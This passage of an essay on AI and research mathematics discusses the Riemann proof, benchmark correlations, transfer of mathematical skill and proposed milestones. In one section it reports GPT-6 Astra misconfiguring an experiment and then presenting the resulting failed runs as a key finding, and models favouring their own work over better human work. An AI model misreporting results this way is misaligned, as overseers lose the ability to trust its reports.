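De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs don't meet this condition. In their view, a proof is special because it lets readers see for themselves that a theorem is true, without trusting anyone's word, and readers can't do that with an argument they can't follow.

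Under the formal definition, a proof can be valid whether or not people understand it. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's version, in which a proof is a list of formal statements. Each is either an axiom or a statement *B* for which both *A* and "*A* implies *B*" appear earlier in the list. A computer can check such a list, and anyone can rerun the check of the Riemann proof, so people can accept the theorem without taking Anthropic's word for it, though they do have to trust the software.

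A proof can be correct without being understood. Kevin Buzzard, quoted by Fortune (2026), describes understanding something as making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could work it out again. Someone who knows that two odd numbers have an odd product can reject four million as the value of 131 × 137 without multiplying. Nobody understands the Riemann proof this way yet, and McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

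A second reply is that understanding can come later, and the much shorter rewrite of the Riemann proof is a step towards that. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge said he let the original grow without trying to make it readable, and that he was joking when he put the prose draft at 250,000 pages. The draft has about 60,000. Some of the obscurity therefore comes from how he and Claude wrote the proof, and may not be inherent in the mathematics. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) says that people may learn new methods from machine proofs but predicts that understanding will lag far behind.

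The second reply seems right about what is possible, though nobody can promise that a short explanation exists. The disagreement about what AI can do is mostly about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede's definition doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis any less certain, and the formal definition doesn't show that Claude can explain why it is true. Tao's practical rule is that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear expert talk about it.

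### Skills that AI lacks and roles that people may keep

The claim that AI cannot choose good questions is about ability, and it is easy to confuse with the claim that people should choose the questions, which is about their role. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) calls deciding what to prove "an exercise of human judgment", which could mean either. A better model might prove the first claim wrong but would not affect the second. Community acceptance in Tao's fourth stage is also mainly a matter of role, because it consists of mathematicians taking up a result. An AI system that can't supply it is therefore not failing at a task.

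In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) argues that mathematicians should stop using AI even if it is good at mathematics. He begins with a test in which Ronnie Cheng gave an AI system the problem from a paper he had finished but not released, and the system solved it with an equivalent proof and wrote a paper. Weinreich regards doing mathematics as an end in itself, much as an athlete aims to play well and not just to win. He also thinks that people come to understand an argument by writing it up themselves, so they would lose more understanding if AI wrote better papers.

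In his Fields Medal lecture in July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman suggested that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs, according to Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in *ICM 2026*. Tsimerman was about to take leave to work at an AI company, so he isn't a neutral observer. But he had also stopped taking graduate students because he couldn't assure them of research careers, which suggests that he believes his forecast. The experiments on taste give it modest support, since models already predict some of what mathematicians value, but there is much less evidence that AI can invent good definitions.

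If Tsimerman is right, mathematicians could still choose their own questions and work out their own explanations, but some would lose the part of mathematics they enjoy most. For Tsimerman, that is solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

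## Whether mathematical ability carries over to other work

Most work is not mathematics, so a claim of general ability also needs evidence from other fields. The most direct evidence on whether mathematical ability carries over comes from experiments that train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on other tasks.

### Training a model on mathematics alone

For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues took copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and trained them further on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to reproduce a larger model's solutions, but only those with the right final answer. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions, and training made the ones with right answers more likely.

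The team then tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. These are the average scores, using the fine-tuned copy that was better at mathematics:

| Benchmarks | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning: science, code, planning, medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning: conversation, instructions, common sense, false claims | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

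(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved the model's reasoning outside mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning badly damaged its other abilities. The model's score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42% after supervised fine-tuning, but was 70% after reinforcement learning.

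Huan and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning makes small adjustments to what a model already writes, while fine-tuning makes it write more like another model. They asked both copies for a resignation email. The reinforcement-learning copy's answer had only 14 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. The fine-tuned copy's answer had 158, including many words like "wait" and "alternatively" that belong in the solution of a hard problem. But the team used a learning rate fifty times as high for fine-tuning, which may account for some of the difference.

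To measure transfer, the team divided the average relative gain on a group of benchmarks by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the result for tasks with little reasoning was

0.516 / 1.759 ≈ 29%.

Most of this gain comes from one benchmark, CoQA, which consists of questions in a conversation about a passage. The CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. The gains on the other three benchmarks were 9%, 1% and 14%, and without CoQA the overall gain would be about 5%.

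The planning benchmark has a similar effect on the results for other reasoning. The original model scored 10.7% on it, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and all the trained copies scored above 65%. The original probably failed to answer in the required form, so much of this gain may not come from better planning. The reinforcement-learning copy's gains of 15 points in graduate-level science and 11 in programming are more convincing, because it had practised neither during this training.

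A wider comparison of released models showed the same split. All nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning did worse on tasks that require little reasoning than the models they were built from, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning did better. The controlled experiment is better evidence, because the released models differ in other ways and some had also trained on subjects such as chemistry and business.

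This result suggests that training on mathematics can help a model solve other problems that have definite answers. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the methods behind its olympiad gold were general-purpose. But a small model trained on short-answer problems is very different from a system that writes research proofs, and none of the twelve benchmarks involves a long project.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

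The evidence about leading models is mostly correlational. Much of it comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model *m* has a capability *C<sub>m</sub>*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a slope *α<sub>b</sub>*. The predicted score is

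1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)</sup>).

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. If the slope is 2 and the model's capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 88%. A program then finds the values that best fit the actual scores, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

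Ho and colleagues say that no single number can really capture what a model can do, but on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a different analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum accounts for about half of the variation. Its main weights, including those for mathematics, are all positive. A mock AIME exam has a weight of 0.28, close to the 0.29 of a programming benchmark, while FrontierMath's hardest tier has a lower weight of 0.19.

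Models also rank similarly on different tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. Spearman found a similar pattern in people. However, Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. Models' scores could be perfectly correlated even if all the models were bad at most things.

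Mathematics departs from the common factor in the second-best weighted sum, which gives positive weights to office work and computer use but −0.26 to FrontierMath's hardest tier. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude", because Anthropic's models scored highest on it. This weighted sum was only borderline significant, but later data fit the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found it across most generations of Claude, though the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point in two recent models.

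OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile, stronger in mathematics than in software engineering. Lee gives it 170 for mathematics, 166 overall and 164 for software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The mathematics score means that Astra does as well on the math benchmarks as a model with a general score of 170 would. For scale, Epoch AI says that when the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

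These are only relative strengths. Six months after Epoch AI reported that Claude underperformed at mathematics, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude.

### Why correlated scores don't show transfer

Newer models usually have more computing power, better data and more engineering effort behind them, which can raise every score at once. Suppose a model's mathematical score is *E* + *u* and its writing score is *E* + *v*. Here *E* is the effect of this shared investment, and *u* and *v* are independent effects of special training. If *u* and *v* vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is

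Var(*E*) / (Var(*E*) + Var(*u*)).

With Var(*E*) = 8 and Var(*u*) = 2, the correlation is 0.8. But extra practice at mathematics changes only *u*, so it does not improve writing. Scores can therefore correlate strongly even when practice at one skill does not improve the other.

The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. If all the models come from the same few months, Var(*E*) might be only 0.5, which would lower the correlation to 0.2. Epoch AI warns that the range affects its own figures too, because models released years apart rank similarly on almost any test. Its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI thinks such long spans also help explain the high correlations for FrontierMath.

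In its analysis of weighted sums, Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from models with similar results. This could make the common factor look stronger than it is.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each ability.

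Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. That spending isn't conclusive either, because it could be worthwhile even if skills transfer well. Huan and colleagues' experiment fits neither extreme, because training on mathematics raised scores in science and programming, but by much less than in mathematics.

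### Programming contests and paid projects

Programming contests are the closest equivalent to the IMO outside mathematics. At the 2025 final of the ICPC, the top contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). This result adds little evidence of breadth, because contest programs, like olympiad problems, are short and precisely specified, and a computer can test them.

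Longer programming jobs were harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models worked for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch. By July 2026 the best score was 56%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers work much less like mathematics. It includes 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The projects have no answer key, but the evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

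In October 2025, three months after the olympiad golds, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The companies had not released their gold-medal systems, so the two results come from different models. Results from 2026 allow a closer comparison, using First Proof's research problems. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the figure for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the other two.

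| Model | First Proof problems solved, out of 10 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 (Pro version, second batch) | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (in the Siege harness, third batch) | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 (third batch) | about 21% |

GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many research problems as Opus 5.5 but was no better at freelance work. The comparison is rough because Siege left some problems unanswered and the second batch had different problems. But mathematical ability doesn't determine how well a model does at freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 41.3%, in November 2026.

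OpenAI's figures for Astra show a similar gap. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI also tested whether models could do its staff's work, such as planning research, designing graphics and writing short articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Any score below 100% means a person still has to fix the work.

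One of Astra's mistakes shows how running experiments differs from proving theorems. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Lean rejects a proof with an invalid step, but the experiment had no similar check to catch the error in its set-up.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which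 is a serious weakness when nobody else checks their work.

### Two readings and their predictions

These results may mean that AI remains uneven and is strongest where a program can check the answer. A proof checker can score millions of training attempts, while a client's opinion of an architectural plan is slow and expensive to get. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. Long office projects, whose requirements are scattered across emails and meeting notes, are harder still. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on a benchmark of such projects but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

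How easily work can be checked can't explain all the unevenness, though. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering, even though programs can test much of that work. Developers' choices about what to train for probably matter too.

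The other reading is that the weak areas are also improving quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest puzzle benchmark based on Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and thinks its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors.

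Games and puzzles have clear winning conditions, so they fit the first reading just as well. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for the second, because people judge the work. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026. Some of the increase by July came from better software around the models. The index also leaves out projects that require dealing with people, which may be harder to automate.

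If the first reading is right, models will keep proving hard theorems, but they will improve at open-ended work only as fast as developers find ways to train and grade each kind. A model could then settle another famous conjecture without getting any better at freelance projects. If the second reading is right, scores should keep rising on all kinds of work, including unfamiliar ones. The odds that the best agent succeeds on a Remote Labor Index project rose by a factor of about 27 in thirteen months. Another rise of that size would take its score from 41% to about 95% by the end of 2027, unless the remaining projects are much harder.

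In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, made more cautious forecasts about when AI could do some of his own tasks. In the forecasts, which Epoch AI published, he gave AI a 5% chance of being able to analyse data and write a publishable article about it by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. Epoch AI has since dropped one simpler task, making a basic chart, from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

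A rising score doesn't show whether the improvement came from transfer or from practice at the kind of work being tested. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have practised, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for the models.

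## Milestones proposed for genuine research mathematics

Before AI had solved any famous open problem, several people proposed milestones it would have to reach to count as a real research mathematician. AI has since passed some of them, years earlier than most forecasters expected.

### Litt's bet on papers of the highest quality

In March 2025 Daniel Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, on whether AI would be able, by March 2030, to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Under the terms given in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu 2025), the AI must work on its own, without detailed mathematical guidance, and may use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt decides whether the papers are good enough.

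Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so he would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding. Offering those odds made sense only if he thought the chance was lower. He thought AI was quite likely to contribute to such a paper by then, but quite unlikely to write one alone.

He changed his mind within a year. In February 2026 he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," in a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded the bet in August, days after OpenAI released its results on ten open problems. In an interview that month, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said AI still hadn't done what the bet required but he expected it to very soon.

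The concession therefore shows what Litt expected, not what AI had done. Each of the best-known results fails to meet one of the terms. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture may be good enough for a top journal, but the problem is in geometry. The Riemann hypothesis is in number theory, but Alpöge guided much of the work on its proof.

Litt told Be Giant that, besides misjudging the timing, he had wrongly imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He said the models' best work instead covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He thinks they still lack many human skills but partly make up for this with superhuman knowledge. If he is right, winning the bet would show less about AI than he originally assumed.

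### A deep conjecture, relativity and a game like Go

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants evidence of a different kind of ability. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, discuss three tests that he would set:

- come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, and not merely solve one;
- arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, using only what people knew in 1910;
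- invent a game as elegant as Go, and not merely a new strategy for it.

Hassabis would want several achievements like these before considering a system a candidate for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In February 2026 he moved the cutoff for the relativity test to 1911 and said that a system that passed it would be AGI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

Some researchers have tried versions of the relativity test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the observations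 were related. A second team's model, with a training cutoff of 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some of its training documents were misdated or contained later material.

These failures are weak evidence about AI in general because the models were small. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models trained on historical text. The largest has 13 billion parameters and Hla's has about 3 billion, far fewer than today's leading models.

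A modern model can't take the test because it has read about relativity, and hiding the theories' names doesn't solve this. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, for example Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's aether. It was right 87% of the time when it could see the names. With the names hidden, it did no better than chance overall, but it still got the relativity case right every time because the expression (1 − *v*²)<sup>−1/2</sup> identifies the theory. A fair test needs a large model trained only on old, correctly dated text.

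### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

Shortly after Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that over three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. In the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, though the same process might get there. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at improving AI.

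People had already used the Riemann hypothesis as an example, but not all of them meant it as a warning sign. Williams mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom's story is about a system that takes its goal too far, and it doesn't imply that a proof would itself be a sign of danger. Litt's use was closer to Yudkowsky's, because Litt had treated a proof as a test well beyond the olympiad golds. Tao explained in March 2026 why such problems make good tests. Mathematicians prize them because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields.

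Few forecasters saw the proof coming. The dates below are from Metaculus and Mowshowitz, and the probability is from a small market, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*

| When | Forecast for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Proof in December 2059 |
| February 2026 | 75% chance of no proof by 2028 |
| July 2026 | Proof in the 2040s |
| Just before the announcement | Proof in 2035 |

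The first forecast was wrong by 33 years and the last by about nine. Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035. People with excellent forecasting records also did badly. Williams reports that these "superforecasters" gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. It later recognised that its biggest error was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

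Some broader forecasts did better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. Counting substantial assistance made the condition much easier to meet. Hassabis made a bolder prediction in January 2025, when he said that his company would have a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within a year to a year and a half, according to Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*. OpenAI, a competitor, released its version 20 months after his prediction.

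P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, traders raised the market price for an answer before 2028 from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

### How flaws make a milestone less informative

A milestone is informative if an optimist and a sceptic give it very different probabilities. Let *a* be the probability someone gives to AI's having the ability that a milestone is meant to test, and let *f* be the chance that AI passes without that ability. It might do so by a narrow shortcut, with a lot of human help or because the judge is lenient. If AI with the ability always passes, the total chance of a pass is

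*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Suppose that *a* is 0.5 for the optimist and 0.05 for the sceptic.

| *f* | Optimist's chance of a pass | Sceptic's chance of a pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 24% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 52.5% | 1.4 |

With a one-in-five chance of an undeserved pass, the milestone loses most of its value as evidence.

Choosing the milestone after seeing the results also weakens the evidence. Suppose there are 50 famous problems, and the optimist gives each a 10% chance of falling to AI within some period, while the sceptic gives each 2%. If they name one problem beforehand, a solution favours the optimist by 5 to 1. If a solution to any of the 50 counts and the problems are independent, the chances of at least one solution are 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99% and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%, so the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1.

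A good milestone is therefore fixed in advance, so that no one can pick the best result later. It also has clear rules about human help and an independent judge, and it can't be met by a narrow method. The next table scores five proposals. One is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a forecasting question about when AI will settle a Millennium problem on its own and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035.

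| Milestone | Fixed in advance | No picking afterwards | Clear about human help | No narrow route | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Millennium problem by AI alone | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Litt–Besiroglu bet | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| General relativity from old knowledge | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
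| A conjecture as deep as Riemann's | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The Riemann hypothesis works well as a milestone, except that nobody had agreed whether a proof by a mathematician working with AI would count. The Manifold market did separate the two cases, giving 20% to a joint proof and only 3% to a proof by AI alone. The Litt–Besiroglu bet has strict rules about human help, but it lets a system choose its topic. Its judge, Litt, also had money at stake, though his early concession shows that this didn't bias him much. In the relativity test, a hint can give away the crucial step, as when Hla supplied the thought experiment about a falling lift that had helped Einstein. Hassabis's conjecture test targets the most interesting ability but is the loosest of the five, because a company could generate thousands of conjectures and present the best one.

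### One proof and two disagreements

Yates expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult" mental work. Williams suggests that the same systems might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because the proof is strong evidence that AI can surpass humans at mathematics but weak evidence that it can handle everyday tasks.

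Take first two people who disagree about whether AI can do deep mathematics. Suppose that at the start of 2026 the optimist gave the Riemann hypothesis a 5% chance of falling that year, and the sceptic gave it 0.5%. The proof multiplies the odds in the optimist's favour by

0.05 / 0.005 = 10.

Someone who had trusted the two views equally should now give the optimist's about 91%.

Two people might both expect AI to become superb at mathematics but disagree about whether this will carry over to other work. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* gives the familiar reason for doubt, which is that most jobs lack the automatic checking that seems to have driven much of AI's progress in mathematics. The doubter might have given the proof a 4% chance and the other person 5%. The ratio is only 1.25, so the proof would raise a neutral observer's confidence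 that the ability carries over from 50% to 56%. The figures in both examples are invented, but settling the second disagreement would still require a milestone from work that no program can check.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

Optimists complain that each time AI passes a test, sceptics replace it with a harder one. Events in 2026 seem to support this complaint. Early in the year, Litt told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as a low- or mid-tier IMO problem. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) judged that no single result was "a world-beating breakthrough". By the summer, according to *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), mathematicians were saying that AI could execute ideas but not choose a direction.

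In August, Timothy Gowers argued that the widely quoted AI breakthroughs in mathematics were counterexamples, not proofs, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. A solver can find a counterexample by guessing until one object works, but a proof has to cover every case. Three months later, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and critics were asking whether anyone understood the proof.

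But these remarks came from different people, and most described what AI could do at the time. None of these people had promised to call AI a real mathematician once it passed the next test. Gowers's distinction was also specific enough that a new result could make it outdated, as the proof of the local smoothing conjecture did in October.

When an AI passes a test, people may also learn that the test measured the wrong thing. Litt had expected one *Annals*-quality paper to imply a broad ability, then saw that models could produce one with a narrower ability. It would be silly to keep using such a test, but replacing it fairly means admitting what it did show, paying any bets on it, and specifying the new test before anyone knows the result.

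By that standard, some revisions are legitimate only for the future. In *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, Dahlgren quotes a prediction that mathematicians will stop accepting "raw", "undigested" proofs as solutions. This may be a good rule for deciding what mathematics is worth publishing, but it doesn't make an earlier forecast that AI was nowhere near a proof any more accurate.

Optimists can also change the standard for a milestone by counting joint work as AI's alone. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the European Mathematical Society pointed out in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the paper itself acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models.

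### Milestones passed and still standing

In *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom recalls a milestone he suggested for AI in March 2023, which was to independently write a passable PhD dissertation in mathematics. In May 2026, after Gowers tried GPT-5.5 Pro on research questions, Haggstrom judged that it had come very close.

Proof length also seemed to be a barrier. In *Nature AI Better*, a 2026 magazine feature, Google's Thang Luong said that models at the time could manage proofs of three or four pages, but not a hundred. AI has since helped write far longer ones. But length is a poor milestone, because a system can reach it by writing wordy proofs. Anthropic's rewrite of the original Riemann proof, for example, removed more than 99% of it.

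Chenyang An, in *Forward looking*, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would both write and check research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician. Whether they do may depend on whether the mathematicians are tested in their own fields. ProofCouncil's nine solutions in First Proof's third batch covered many different fields, and few mathematicians could match that with a day per problem. The comparison would be much closer if each problem went to a specialist in its field.

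| Milestone | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A passable dissertation | Nearly passed in May, in Haggstrom's judgement |
| A famous general statement, not a counterexample | Passed in October |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Passed in November, with an expert's guidance |
| Better proofs than the median mathematician | Depends on the comparison |
| *Annals*-quality number theory by AI alone | Conceded, but not shown |
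| A Millennium problem by AI alone, in a journal | Standing |
| General relativity from old knowledge | Standing |
| A conjecture as deep as Riemann's | Standing |
| A new theory that other mathematicians adopt | Standing |

In the post that Marginal Revolution quotes, Litt describes the last milestone by asking whether a language model could invent schemes or perfectoid spaces. Schemes are a very general kind of geometric space that Alexander Grothendieck introduced around 1960, and modern algebraic geometry depends on them. Peter Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces about fifty years later, and number theorists quickly took them up.

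To make this a proper test, a developer could publish a definition that its system had proposed, along with a complete record of what people had told the system. Years later, an independent panel would count the papers whose main theorems need the definition. It would have to exclude papers written by AI, because the developer could otherwise generate papers that use the definition. A system with only narrow abilities would find this test hard to pass, but the results wouldn't be available before the 2030s.

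Litt also suggests smaller steps that experts could judge sooner, such as an interesting new definition or an argument that a specialist in the area wouldn't find routine. He calls inventing something like schemes a high bar and doubts that he could do it himself. Very few mathematicians have done it, so AI could do excellent research for years without meeting that bar.
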